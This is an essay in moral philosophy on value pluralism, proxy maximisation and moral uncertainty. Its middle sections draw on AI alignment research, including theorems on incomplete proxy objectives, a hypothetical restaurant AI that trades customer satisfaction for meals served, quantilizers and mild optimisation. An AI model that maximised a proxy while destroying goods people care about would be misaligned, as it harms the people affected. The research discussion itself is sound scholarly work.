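Parfit also considered a harder argument. It starts with 1,000 people at welfare level 100. The first change raises them to 101 and adds a billion people at 95. This seems better, since the original people gain and everyone else has an excellent life. The second change puts everyone at 99. The original 1,000 people lose 2 each, but the other billion gain 4 each, and everyone is equal. If both changes are improvements, a much larger population is better even though each person is slightly worse off than the original 1,000 were at the start. Repeating the argument would then lead to the conclusion that a vast population with lives barely worth living is better still.

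Parfit accepted that the first change was an improvement but denied that the second was. He said that the two worlds are only imprecisely equal, because the best lives are slightly worse in the second. He admitted that this isn't plausible in itself, but he found the Repugnant Conclusion harder to believe. His view is still hard to accept. The people who lose 2 keep nearly everything that made their lives excellent, yet Parfit has to say that their small loss is enough to stop a total gain of 4 billion from making the second world better. Lexical priority is convincing when we compare a great human life with a lizard's, but much less so when we compare two great human lives.

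### When neither option is better

Parfit's answer assumes that two options might not be equally good even if neither is better. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, examines an argument for this. Suppose you judge that neither a career in law nor a career in philosophy is better than the other, and then the lawyer's salary rises by $1,000. If the two careers had been exactly equally good, the improved legal career would now be better than the philosophical one. But it doesn't seem to be, so the original careers weren't equally good.

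The same can happen with the forest. After long thought, our council member may judge that felling most of it is neither better nor worse than felling none. If someone then finds a way to get one more unit of welfare from felling most of it, that plan improves, but she may still be unable to call it better than felling none.

Perhaps she doesn't know which plan is better. Chang replies with a case where ignorance is a less likely explanation. You taste a cup of coffee and a cup of tea, and neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better than the first cup of tea, but not better than the coffee. You know how they taste, so it is odd to say that one of them must taste better to you without your knowing it. Other philosophers think "better" is vague. Like "bald", it has borderline cases, so there may be no definite answer about which plan is better.

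Whichever explanation is right, a maximiser has to decide. The usual advice is to choose an option that isn't worse than any other. This still rules out a plan with 79 units of welfare and 40 of forest, which is clearly worse than felling most, however she weighs welfare against forest.

The advice can lead her to a worse plan if she applies it to each choice separately. Suppose she first chooses to fell none. She later gets the chance to switch to a slightly worse version of felling most, which isn't worse than felling none, so she switches. Then she switches to a slightly worse version of felling none. Each switch seemed permissible, but her final plan is worse than her first. John Broome answers that by choosing to fell none over felling most, she also chose it over worse versions of felling most, and that she should stick to that decision unless she is willing to disown it.

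Risk raises a different puzzle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Caspar Hare. Suppose a coin toss will decide which plan the city adopts, and the council has to choose between two arrangements. Under the first, the city fells most of the trees on heads and none on tails, and gets a small bonus either way. Under the second, it fells none on heads and most on tails, with no bonus. If the bonus is too small to make either plan better than the other, the first arrangement's result is no better than the second's, whichever way the coin lands. Hare thinks we should still choose the first, because both arrangements give each plan a 50% chance and only the first adds a bonus. That seems right, but it means we can't always choose by comparing the results for heads and tails separately.

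### Refusing to merge the goods

In *The Dimensions of Consequentialism*, Peterson thinks it is a mistake to combine different goods into a single overall score. Suppose we can give Alice 100 units of welfare and Bob 50, or give each of them 60. The first option has more total welfare, and the second has more equality. Peterson concludes that each option is partly right and partly wrong.

This describes the conflict well, but Alice and Bob still need a decision. Peterson recommends choosing at random, with better odds for options that have more "moral force". An option's moral force is its degree of rightness multiplied by the amount of value at stake.

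Bader argues that Peterson's method brings back the comparisons between values that Peterson wanted to avoid. To work out the odds, Peterson rates how well an option satisfies each consideration on a scale from 0 to 1, so that he can compare these ratings. But if we can compare how right an option is with respect to equality and with respect to welfare, it is hard to see why we can't compare the values themselves. Bader adds that randomising can be plainly irrational. If one act produces slightly more welfare than another and nothing else is at stake, the second act is almost right, so Peterson's method gives it a good chance of being chosen.

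A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suggests that degrees of rightness may make little practical difference. It describes a man who can either console a child who has dropped her ice cream or save one of two drowning swimmers. Consoling the child might be right to a very high degree, but he should obviously save a swimmer because so much more is at stake. In cases like this, Peterson's theory has nearly the same implications as ordinary consequentialism, except that it leaves a small chance of consoling the child.

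### Do welfarists have exact weights?

None of the rules above supplies the exchange rates that Sidgwick asked pluralists for. If that counts against pluralism, it also counts against most forms of welfarism.

Even a hedonist has to weigh a short agony against a long dull ache, pleasure against pain, and one person's feelings against another's. Parfit denied that there is any exact scale for weighing the intensity of pain against its length, and thought five minutes of ecstasy couldn't be "precisely 7.6 times better" than ten hours of amusement. Desire theorists have similar trouble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that we can learn what Jones and Smith each prefer by seeing what they choose, but we can't learn whose preference is stronger this way.

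An objective-list theorist also has to weigh friendship, knowledge and pleasure against each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) notes that if "well-being" is just a label for different things, a theory that values only well-being may have one value in name only. Moving knowledge from *N* to *W* therefore leaves us no more certain how to weigh it against pleasure.

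Pluralists face all of these comparisons and must also weigh welfare against everything else. (Someone who is unsure which value theory is true also needs a way to compare amounts of value across theories.) So Sidgwick's challenge gives hedonists some advantage, but the difference is only one of degree. Welfarists give the forest itself an exact weight of zero, but the exactness is no evidence that the weight is correct, and a wrong weight can lead a maximiser to choose badly.

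Rough weights are often good enough. Suppose our council member uses a weighted sum but is sure only that *k* is between 0.55 and 0.7. She should fell most of the forest, since that plan scores highest throughout the range. If she is sure only that *k* is between 0.6 and 0.9, she can't choose between felling most and felling none, but she can rule out felling all.

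## What goes wrong when a maximiser leaves a good out?

Leaving forests out of the ranking has the same effect as giving them a weight of zero. If forests have value of their own, this is a mistake. It may be minor or very serious, depending largely on how far the council goes in pursuing the goods it does count.

### The last few gains

Toby Ord, a philosopher who helped to found the effective altruism movement, described the problem in a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on doing good with their careers. Suppose you want to increase one thing, and you rank all the ways of doing so by how much they would increase it. If you are willing to do everything on the list, you will end up taking options near the bottom that barely increase it but wreck several things you aren't tracking.

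Ord's example is someone who takes up running. At first the runner gets faster, fitter and happier. But the life that would give them their fastest possible time may leave no room for a career or close relationships. Ord sees the same pattern in government targets. A target for hospital waiting times works well for a while, until staff start to rush patients through and the quality of care falls.

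Ord also thinks the last gains matter less than maximisers suppose. If you can save 1 life, 99 lives or 100 lives, a maximiser says that only saving 100 is right. But saving 99 is nearly as good, and the important thing is to avoid saving only 1. So someone who stops a little short of the maximum gives up little of the chosen good and may protect much else that matters.

Leaving out a good does damage when that good competes with the counted ones for the same limited money, time or land. Sorting options by their payoff doesn't guarantee that the last ones are destructive. A hospital with unlimited money could keep cutting waiting times by hiring more doctors, and care would not suffer.

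### Happiness and beauty

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), illustrates this competition with a model of two goods. Let *x* be the amount of happiness in the world and *y* the amount of beauty. Neither can fall below 0, and the value of the world is *x + y*. Resources are limited, so a world is possible only if

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

We can think of 20 as the total available. Three units of a good use 8, four units use 16, and each further unit doubles the amount used.

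The best plan is to spend 10 on each good. This buys about 3.32 units of each, for a total value of 6.64. Someone who maximises happiness alone will cut beauty to 0, which still uses 1 of the budget because 2⁰ = 1. The remaining 19 buys 4.25 units of happiness, so the total value is only 4.25.

Whether this makes the world worse than it was depends on the starting point. If the world starts with 3 units of each good, its value falls from 6 to 4.25. If it starts with 2 of each, its value rises from 4 to 4.25, because that starting point used only 8 of the available 20.

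Suppose we start with 3 units each of happiness and beauty and gradually increase happiness. The 4 spare units of budget are enough to raise happiness to 3.58 without reducing beauty. This brings the total to 6.58, almost the best possible. After that, further gains in happiness require giving up increasing amounts of beauty. By the time happiness reaches 4, beauty has fallen to 2 and the total is back to 6. Gaining the last possible 0.25 units of happiness means giving up the remaining 2 units of beauty.

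| Share of attainable happiness | Happiness | Beauty | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| 99% | 4.21 | 0.63 | 4.84 |
| 94% | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 90% | 3.82 | 2.55 | 6.37 |
| 78% (the best plan) | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |

This is the pattern Ord described. It also shows that "a little short of the maximum" can be too vague to act on, since stopping at 99% recovers only a quarter of the loss, while stopping at 90% recovers nearly all of it.

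The loss would be greater if the values of the goods were multiplied instead of added. The best plan would then be worth about 11, and a world with plenty of happiness and no beauty would be worth nothing. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) suggests that the value of the future may work like this, so that one serious flaw could ruin an otherwise excellent world.

### When does an omission do harm?

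Neth took the general framework from AI research. People who build AI systems usually can't write down everything they care about, so they give the system a proxy, a simplified objective used in place of the true one. If a pluralist is right about what has value, the hedonist's objective is also a proxy.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) describes a website that recommends posts or videos. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Users have limited attention, so these goods compete. If the designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement quality, overall value rises at first, then levels off and falls. In the paper's simulation, this happened whichever two goods the designers chose.

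Their general model allows any number of goods. True value rises with each good, and so does the use of resources. Each good has a minimum level, and the proxy counts only some of the goods. They first prove that if maximising the proxy leads to a stable final state, every omitted good will be at its minimum in that state. If some beauty were left, for example, the maximiser could destroy a little of it, use the freed resources to produce more happiness and get a higher score, so it would not yet have reached the maximum.

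This needn't be a disaster, since the floor might not be very low. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives a necessary and sufficient condition for when it can be one. When the condition holds, maximising any incomplete proxy will eventually push true value down to any given level, however terrible, or below it, provided that the floor of an omitted good is low enough.

The condition is that, for every level of value, the states within the budget that are at least that good form a compact (here, closed and bounded) set. Roughly, if you keep changing the world in any one direction, you will eventually either exceed the budget or make things bad. The condition does not involve the floors.

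The two-good model meets the theorem's condition. To see what the theorem implies, suppose that ugliness counts against a world, so beauty can fall below zero, to a minimum of −100. Someone who maximises happiness will now reduce beauty to −100, because this frees up the last unit of the budget and raises happiness from 4.25 to 4.32. The total value is then about −96, since happiness has risen by 0.07 units and beauty has fallen by 100.

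One of Neth's two objections to the compactness condition is that it is too weak to show that maximising a proxy will actually make things worse. The theorem concerns what would happen if the floors were low enough, and they may not be. In the original model, beauty can't fall below 0, and someone who starts with 2 units of each good ends up slightly ahead even though the condition holds.

The other objection is that the compactness condition is too strong, because it rules out any theory on which there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth replaces the value *x + y* with 1/(1 + e^−(*x + y*)), which lies between 0 and 1 and keeps every world in the same order. The best plan is still 3.32 of each good, and maximising happiness still leads to a world without beauty, but the condition now fails. Some philosophers also think we should prefer bounded measures of value, because unbounded ones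 cause trouble in choices under uncertainty.

Neth proposes two conditions that avoid these problems. Minimal Balance holds if every best possible world has more than the minimum of at least one omitted good. Maximising the proxy then can't lead to a best world, because it drives all omitted goods to their minimum. Actual Balance, which is stronger, holds if the present world has more than the minimum of some omitted good and every possible world with only the minimum of that good would be worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy must then eventually leave us worse off than we are now. The two-good model satisfies Actual Balance with 3 units of each good, but not with 2.

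These conditions also require fewer assumptions about how precisely we can measure value. Minimal Balance requires only that some worlds are best. Actual Balance requires us to say which worlds are better than others, but not by how much.

These conditions are much better, but they rely mostly on a judgement about value. Anyone who accepts Actual Balance already thinks that no achievable amount of happiness could make up for losing the omitted good entirely. Neth supports Minimal Balance by imagining goods as parties who bargain over a fixed budget, and points out that a good bargain would give something to at least one of the parties whose interests the proxy ignores. But it isn't clear that goods have a claim to a share, as people do. Suppose happiness and beauty take the same resources to produce, and a unit of happiness is always worth two units of beauty. Then the best world has no beauty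 in it, and leaving beauty out of the objective does no harm.

So whether Actual Balance holds for beauty or wilderness depends on how much they are worth. If Moore was right that beauty nobody sees has negligible value, a world without poverty or disease would be better than ours even if it contained no unseen beauty. A welfarist who was wrong about unseen beauty would then have made only a small mistake. Actual Balance is easier to believe for large goods such as knowledge or freedom, at least if these are not already part of welfare.

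These results also describe only the end point of maximising, not how long it takes to do damage. A charity with a modest budget may never get near that point. In the two-good model, someone who starts with 2 of each good can double their happiness before having to give up any beauty.

### Counting every good at the wrong rate

This kind of loss can happen even when the objective includes every good. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) consider what they call a tradeoff proxy, an objective that rises with everything people care about but may trade goods off at the wrong rates.

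In some worlds, no good can increase unless another decreases. In the two-good model, these worlds lie along a curve from all happiness and no beauty to all beauty and no happiness. Maximising a tradeoff proxy always leads to such a world, so it never wastes resources. But Cross and colleagues prove that when the possible worlds are limited in extent, at least one tradeoff proxy leads to the worst world on the curve.

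One example is an AI system that runs a restaurant and is scored on both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. More of either always improves its score, but for some ways of weighing the two, the highest-scoring plan is to serve as many meals as possible with no regard for satisfaction.

In Neth's model, giving beauty a quarter of its correct weight leads to 4 units of happiness and 2 of beauty, the same outcome that someone who counts only happiness would reach by stopping at 94%. A weight below 1/19 leads to no beauty, because even the first unit would require giving up too much happiness. Counting beauty at such a low weight therefore makes no difference to the outcome.

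The theorem shows only that such a proxy exists, and the paper doesn't estimate how likely anyone is to end up with one. In the two-good model, quite large errors in the weights are tolerable. Any weight between a quarter and four times the correct one gives a total value of at least 6, about 90% of the best. Half the correct weight gives 97% of the best. This helps pluralists who can't give the exact exchange rates Sidgwick demanded, but it depends on costs that rise steeply as one good crowds out the other. If costs didn't rise, a small error in the weights could send the whole budget to the wrong good.

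### Count more, or push less hard?

A maximiser who fears having left something out can broaden the objective or stop short of the maximum.

A broader objective is the better remedy when we can name and roughly weigh the goods left out. The council member can use it to decide which forests to save and how much to give up for them. Neth also suggests a way to work out how much effort a broader objective is worth. In the two-good model, maximising happiness alone produces 2.4 fewer units of value than the best plan, so it would be worth giving up as much as 2.4 units to find and use the correct objective.

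The remedy works only for the goods on the list. Suppose the council adds beauty to its objective but forgets knowledge. The argument above still applies, so maximising will now reduce knowledge to its floor to increase happiness and beauty.

Pursuing a goal less aggressively can help protect even goods nobody has thought of. In *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* (2022), Holden Karnofsky argued that maximising anything means putting everything else aside for it, which is a terrible idea unless you are sure you have chosen the right thing. Effective altruists disagree about what the right thing is, so he recommended pluralism and moderation.

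An obvious reply is that a good maximiser wouldn't behave like a fanatic, because people who break promises and neglect their friends usually achieve less, whatever their aim. Karnofsky thinks this is probably true but doubts the argument would restrain everybody. If 80% of a community concluded that maximising requires honesty and 20% concluded that it doesn't, the dishonest minority could do great damage. One reader commented that most pressure on people already encourages moderation, because they want to be liked and to live normal lives, so they may need more reminders to aim high.

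Moderation does worse than maximising if the objective was right all along. In the two-good model, a hedonist who stops at 94% gives up 0.25 units of happiness and, if hedonism is true, gets nothing in return. On a large scale, the last 6% could be many thousands of lives. Ord thinks even a convinced hedonist has a reason to hold back, because most people care about other things too and cooperating with them is worthwhile. But this is a reason to respect their values, so it doesn't apply where nobody else would object.

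Moderation also protects an omitted good only if the maximiser leaves the spare resources alone. I assumed in the table that any resources not spent on happiness went to beauty, but someone who doesn't care about beauty might waste them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that if an AI system can destroy an omitted good for almost no gain, the only safe choice in the worst case is to turn it off immediately. To get a more hopeful result, they had to assume that the system takes from the omitted goods only to increase the ones it counts.

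Another possible remedy is to hold the omitted goods fixed. In the two-good model, someone who starts with 3 units of each good and may not reduce beauty will raise happiness to 3.58, reaching 99% of the best possible total. But nobody has a complete list of the goods to hold fixed. The rule also strongly favours the status quo. A council that followed it could never fell an old tree to build a clinic, even if every pluralist in the city thought the clinic was worth far more.

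AI researchers have looked for more general reasons to limit maximising. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) estimate how much information about our values an objective would have to contain before a very capable AI system could safely maximise it. They put it at roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of alternatives needed in case that outcome proves impossible. They think this could come to millions or billions of terabytes. They also prove that a system can still do some good with an objective containing very little information, if it pursues that objective gently enough. They call this Goldilocks' Law.

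Their estimate is less worrying for moral philosophy than it sounds. It assumes that someone who learns the value of one outcome learns nothing about the value of others or, in a second version, nothing about outcomes outside the same group. But a value theory is useful because it generalises. Someone who learns that pain is bad has learned something about a vast number of outcomes. The estimate is therefore a better argument against listing safe outcomes one by one than against working with a short list of goods.

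The danger of maximising an objective too hard also depends on the kind of errors it contains. Goodhart's law is the saying that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), as very large errors become more common relative to very large amounts of real value, raising the score further goes from useless to harmful. Suppose a donor ranks thousands of charities by estimated benefit. If a few estimates are wildly too high, the top charity is probably there because of an error, and the donor might do better with one near the top. Cross and colleagues favour a similar policy for AI systems. They mention designs called quantilizers, which choose at random from a top fraction of the options instead of always taking the highest-scoring one.

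Neth considers combining the two remedies, which he calls "chill optimization". The maximiser pursues the best proxy it has until things start getting worse, then stops, finds a better proxy and starts again. This seems sensible for a government that uses national income to measure how people are doing. Neth admits that it is often hard to tell whether things are getting worse, since the damage may be delayed or have some other cause.

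There is a further problem when the dispute is about what has value. As beauty drains out of the world, a pluralist will want to stop, but a hedonist will see happiness rising steadily and conclude that everything is going well. Watching the results can reveal a bad measure of something we already care about. It can't show a hedonist that beauty matters. For an error in the value theory itself, the remedies are further moral argument, or a margin of safety that doesn't depend on noticing the error. (Whether to give some weight to goods one merely suspects are real is a question about one's credence in different value theories.)

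### When the extra good is spurious

Adding a good to the objective is also risky, because if that good has no value, any resources used to promote it are wasted. Forethought makes this point about theories of welfare. If friendship, knowledge and beauty are part of a good life, a future full of blissful machines with no autonomy or growth might lose almost everything of value. But if only conscious experience matters, a future of rich and varied human lives might waste enormous resources that could have supported far more bliss.

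The table uses the two-good model to compare these errors. It shows what share of the best attainable value we get, depending on how much weight we give beauty and whether beauty really has value.

| Weight given to beauty | If beauty is worth as much as happiness | If beauty is worth nothing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 100% |
| A quarter as much as happiness | 90% | 94% |
| As much as happiness | 100% | 78% |

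In this example, leaving out a real good is worse than including a spurious one, and a modest weight does well either way. But these results depend on how the two goods trade off. The first units of beauty require giving up little happiness, so even someone who wrongly values beauty highly keeps most of the happiness. Suppose instead that there are 10 units of resources, and each produces one unit of either good, however much of that good there already is. A person who values beauty even slightly more than happiness will then put all 10 units into beauty, and will produce nothing of value if beauty turns out to be worthless.

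Counting a spurious good does little harm when the good comes as a by-product. If a city council funds medical research because it will save lives, it makes almost no difference whether the council also gives a little weight to the knowledge the research produces. The harm comes when that extra weight changes the decision, as when the council funds an observatory instead of a clinic because it has overvalued knowledge.

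Wrongly counting something as a good can waste resources. If a council is wrong to value an unvisited forest, for example, preserving it means giving up better uses of the land. But some mistakes of this kind also harm people directly. If nobody deserves to suffer, a maximiser who counts deserved suffering as a good will cause pain for no benefit, and will cause more of it the harder she maximises. So a proposed good whose pursuit means hurting someone needs much stronger support than one whose pursuit costs a little money.

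## Is uncertainty about value a reason to count more goods?

Many people who know the arguments on both sides are still unsure whether beauty has value. Counting it wastes resources if it has none, but ignoring it can do serious damage if it has a lot. Bykvist (2013), in *Evaluative uncertainty, environmental ethics, and consequentialism*, observed that consequentialists have well-known ways of dealing with uncertainty about what an action will lead to, but that in environmental ethics they had paid much less attention to uncertainty about how good the results would be. For example, a person may be certain that human and animal lives are both valuable but not know how valuable a human is compared with an animal. Some philosophers thought that consequentialists could handle such cases only by radically revising their theory to take account of a person's evidence about value.

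### Averaging over theories

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, propose treating uncertainty about morality in the same way as uncertainty about facts. They start with a person's credence in each moral theory, which is her degree of confidence in it, from 0 to 1. Each theory also gives each option a degree of choiceworthiness, meaning the strength of the reasons for choosing it. For a consequentialist theory, we can take this to be the value of the outcome. The expected choiceworthiness of an option *A* is the average of these values, weighted by credence:

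*EC(A) = p₁V₁(A) + p₂V₂(A) + … + pₙVₙ(A)*

Here *p₁* is her credence in the first theory and *V₁(A)* is the value that theory gives to *A*. She should choose the option with the highest average.

Suppose a council member has a credence of 0.5 in hedonism, 0.3 in objective-list welfarism and 0.2 in pluralism. The table applies the formula to the city's original choice between a clinic and a forest, using each theory's totals.

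| | Hedonism (0.5) | Objective-list welfarism (0.3) | Pluralism (0.2) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 100 | 120 | 120 | 110 |
| Forest | 60 | 75 | 125 | 77.5 |

She opens the clinic. But if the pluralist theory valued the forest itself at 250 instead of 50, the forest's average would rise to 117.5 and she would save it, although she is 80% confident that it has no value of its own. (These sums assume that the three theories measure value in the same units, which is a controversial assumption.)

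An example from MacAskill and colleagues supports treating the two kinds of uncertainty alike. A woman is sure that it would be wrong to eat a person, in the moral sense of the word, but isn't sure whether a chicken is a person. She can't tell whether she is unsure what chickens can experience or unsure which capacities make something a person. If the two kinds of uncertainty called for different treatment, she might need to find out which kind she had before deciding whether to eat chicken, which seems absurd.

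The method would make little difference to someone who could reasonably be certain of one theory. But philosophers disagree widely about these questions, and people tend to be overconfident about hard ones. MacAskill and colleagues cite research in which people who said they were 98% certain of something were wrong about 30% of the time. A convinced hedonist should therefore probably give some credence to the view that other things matter.

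### The one-sided argument

MacAskill and colleagues use this method to argue for promoting non-welfare goods. Some theories give intrinsic value to great works of art or a well-preserved natural environment, while others give them none. They say no reasonable theory gives them negative intrinsic value. So if you are unsure which kind of theory is right, these goods have positive expected value, and you have some reason to promote them.

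There is a similar argument about welfare. On some theories, knowledge and the appreciation of beauty are good for a person in themselves. Hedonists and desire theorists deny this, but they don't think these things are bad for a person in themselves. So someone who wants to benefit people but isn't sure what benefits them has a reason to help them gain knowledge as well as pleasure.

The argument about equality is about who should receive a benefit of a fixed size. Egalitarians and prioritarians would give it to the worse-off person, utilitarians are indifferent, and hardly anybody thinks it is better to give it to the better-off person. Even a fairly confident utilitarian should therefore favour the worse-off person. MacAskill (2019), in *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty*, believed that applying moral uncertainty to welfarism, equality and theories of well-being was new. Earlier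 writers had mostly used it to argue about abortion and eating meat.

To accept all this, a welfarist only has to admit that Moore might have been right about his beautiful world, and Routley about the last people on earth.

The two-good model shows how much difference such an admission can make. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.25 that a unit of beauty is worth as much as a unit of happiness, and 0.75 that beauty is worth nothing. If *x* is happiness and *y* is beauty, her expected objective is *x + 0.25y*. The best plan for that objective is 4 units of happiness and 2 of beauty, the same as when beauty had a quarter of its correct weight.

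| Plan | If beauty counts (0.25) | If beauty doesn't count (0.75) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise happiness: 4.25 happiness, 0 beauty | 4.25 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| Hedge: 4 happiness, 2 beauty | 6.00 | 4.00 | 4.50 |
| Treat beauty as certain to count: 3.32 of each | 6.64 | 3.32 | 4.15 |

Hedging gains 1.75 if beauty counts (6 instead of 4.25) and loses 0.25 if it doesn't, so it has a higher expected value than ignoring beauty even at odds of three to one against beauty counting. But giving beauty the full weight it would have if pluralism were certain has a lower expected value than ignoring it.

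Credence can also be too low to affect what someone should do. As we saw, producing beauty isn't worthwhile in this model if its weight is below 1/19, so a person whose credence in the value of beauty is below about 5% should do what a hedonist would. A reader who thinks unseen beauty has only a 2% chance of mattering, given Moore's later change of mind, can accept the whole argument and still produce none.

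### Could the good be bad?

It is easy to believe that no reasonable theory gives beauty negative value. Other candidates for the list are more controversial.

Retributivists think it is good for some wrongdoers to suffer, but on most other theories their suffering is bad. Suppose an arsonist's pain has a value of −10 on ordinary theories and +5 on a retributivist one. For someone with a credence of 0.25 in retributivism, the pain's expected value is 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × (−10) = −6.25. Her uncertainty gives her a reason to worry somewhat less about the arsonist's pain than about other people's, but she should still want to prevent it. With these numbers, the pain would have positive expected value only if her credence in retributivism were more than two thirds.

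Equality gives one-sided reasons only in the kind of case MacAskill and colleagues describe, where the benefit is the same size whoever gets it. Egalitarians see something good in levelling down, while prioritarians and utilitarians see only a loss, so someone unsure which view is right has reasons on both sides. Desert can complicate even the case where the benefits are equal. If the better-off person is the passer-by who tried to put out the fire and the worse-off person is the arsonist, some reasonable theories will favour the better-off person.

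Goods on the pluralist's list can also conflict. The landlord who secretly read his tenant's diary learned something, which might count in favour of the outcome on a theory that values knowledge but counts against it on one that values privacy. Perhaps no reasonable theory makes knowledge bad in itself, but a plan to increase knowledge can still be bad on some theories because of what else it involves.

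This is a serious problem for wild nature. A forest without animals fits the argument well, since a hedonist gives it no value and a pluralist may give it a lot. But most real forests contain animals that get hungry, fall ill and eat one another. A hedonist who thinks that these animals suffer more than they enjoy their lives will give the forest itself a value of zero, but preserving it a negative value. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.25 that the forest itself is worth 50, and is sure that the lives of its animals have a total value of −20. The forest itself then adds 12.5 in expectation, which brings the total to −7.5, so on these two considerations alone it is better not to preserve the forest. Someone who thinks that the animals mostly enjoy their lives will have two reasons to preserve it. So anyone who uses the one-sided argument to defend wilderness has to decide what life is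 like for the animals there, and how to weigh their pains against their pleasures.

### Paying for it

The argument is very strong when promoting a possible good requires no sacrifice. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Bob, who can walk home by either of two routes that take the same time and effort. One passes great works of architecture. Bob knows the buildings are beautiful and that he will feel nothing when he sees them. If there is some chance that seeing beautiful things is good for him anyway, he should take the route that passes them.

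MacAskill and colleagues credit this case to the philosopher Amanda Askell. It replaces one by the philosopher Brian Weatherson, in which Bob can stop at an art gallery on his way home. Weatherson thought Bob would make no mistake by going straight home, and stipulated that he would lose nothing by visiting the gallery. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this is hard to imagine, because Bob could spend the time doing something he enjoys. If he would enjoy an hour at home, the small chance that art is good for him may not be enough to justify the visit.

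Public decisions are usually like the gallery. Suppose a council member is certain of the objective-list view of welfare and unsure only whether the forest also has value of its own. Apart from that possible value, the clinic is worth 120 to her and the forest 75, a difference of 45. If the forest's own value would be 50, saving the forest is the better choice only if her credence that it has this value is above 0.9. By the one-sided argument, she should give that possible value some weight, but the weight may be far too small to change her vote.

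Small amounts can add up, though. Suppose she has a credence of only 0.05 in each of ten claims about the forest, such as that its age, beauty, wildness or intricacy is valuable in itself, and that each claim would add 50 to the forest's value if true. Each then adds 2.5 in expectation, and together they add 25. Although she finds every claim hard to believe, that total is half the value a convinced pluralist gives the forest.

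Sometimes this is the right result, since ten separate small chances of a large benefit are worth more than one. But the ten claims may all describe one suspicion, that ancient forests matter for their own sake. In that case she should give the suspicion a credence of about 0.05 and count only 2.5. She can guard against counting the same suspicion repeatedly by asking how much value the forest might have of its own, and with what probability, before she lists reasons why it might.

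A long list is less of a problem when each good needs its own resources. If we added goods with credences below 5% to the two-good model, none of them would receive any resources, however many we added. The problem is greatest when one project can be credited with promoting all the goods at once.

### Meat and other complications

MacAskill and colleagues warn against applying one-sided arguments one at a time. Their main example is an argument for vegetarianism. Suppose Harry thinks animals probably don't matter morally. If he eats meat and animals do matter, he does something seriously wrong, while if he eats vegetables he risks only a less enjoyable dinner. So it seems he should eat the vegetables.

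But Harry's choice also affects which animals exist. Buying meat increases demand, which encourages farmers to raise and then kill more animals, but it doesn't kill an animal that is already on a farm. Some of the additional animals, such as cows and sheep, appear to have moderately happy lives. According to total utilitarianism, which adds up all welfare, it may therefore be wrong *not* to buy their meat. If Harry takes seriously the possibility that animals matter, he should also consider whether creating happy animals is good.

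The cost of a strict diet also matters. MacAskill and colleagues used an estimate that about $3,200 could do as much good as saving a life in a poor country. A strict vegetarian diet that costs an extra $1.53 a week would add up to about that much over forty years. If there is some chance that we have strong duties to help people in extreme poverty, eating whatever is cheapest and donating the savings might be better than avoiding meat.

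They think the original argument is basically right about factory-farmed chicken, and they don't conclude that Harry should eat meat. But besides admitting that animals might matter, Harry needs to decide how likely it is that creating happy lives is good and how strong his duties to the poor might be.

The arguments for art and nature have the same problem, because there are one-sided arguments for many other things. In the same chapter, MacAskill and colleagues argue that uncertain people should give extra weight to relieving suffering, since some theories treat it as more important than promoting happiness and no reasonable theory treats it as less important. So if a city can either restore a painting or pay for pain relief, uncertainty strengthens the case for each. If the patients are badly off, the argument about equality favours them as well. Someone who applied the one-sided argument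 only to the painting might conclude that uncertainty favours art, when on balance it strengthens the case for pain relief.

### Following one's favourite theory

A simpler response to uncertainty is to follow the theory you think is most likely to be true. Philosophers call this My Favourite Theory. In the two-good model, someone who follows it will produce no beauty if her credence in pluralism is 0.49, and 3.32 units of it if her credence is 0.51.

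This rule never selects a compromise that no theory ranks first. The plan with 4 units of happiness and 2 of beauty is such a compromise, since hedonists prefer 4.25 units of happiness and pluralists prefer 3.32 of each good. MacAskill and colleagues argue that we should sometimes choose such compromises. They describe a doctor, Susan, who has one vial of medicine and two dying patients, a woman and a chimpanzee. The woman gains 50 units of welfare if she gets the whole vial, the chimpanzee gains 100 if it gets the whole vial, and each gains 49 if Susan splits it. Susan thinks a chimpanzee's welfare is equally likely to count fully or not at all.

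| Option | If only human welfare counts | If both count equally | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to the woman | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split the medicine | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to the chimpanzee | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Splitting the medicine is not the best option on either view, so Susan knows that it is wrong. But it is only slightly wrong whichever view is true, and either of the other options might be a terrible mistake. Most people will think that she should split it.

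My Favourite Theory also depends on how finely we divide theories. Suppose a council member has a credence of 0.6 in pluralism and 0.4 in hedonism, so she saves the forest. She then learns that pluralism has two slightly different versions, and divides her 0.6 equally between them. Saving the forest is still better according to both versions, but hedonism is now her favourite theory, so she fells the forest. Averaging over theories avoids this problem, since two versions with a credence of 0.3 each have the same effect on her decision as one with 0.6, if they give the options the same values.

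*In defence of my favourite theory* (Gustafsson and Torpman, 2014) argues that the rule leads to consistent choices over time and doesn't require anyone to compare amounts of value across theories. Gustafsson and Torpman propose counting two theories as one only if you are certain that you will never face a choice on which they disagree. But pluralists who agree about this forest may disagree about another one, so their theories would still count as different. MacAskill and colleagues point out that a person could then be almost certain that some version of prioritarianism is true, with a credence of 1% in each of 98 versions, and still have to follow utilitarianism because its credence is 2%.

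In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) rejected this objection. He argued that if the 98 versions clearly belong together, there must be a better way to divide up theories, which the rule could use instead. But he gave up My Favourite Theory anyway, because it can lead someone to follow a plan that is worse according to every theory she takes seriously.

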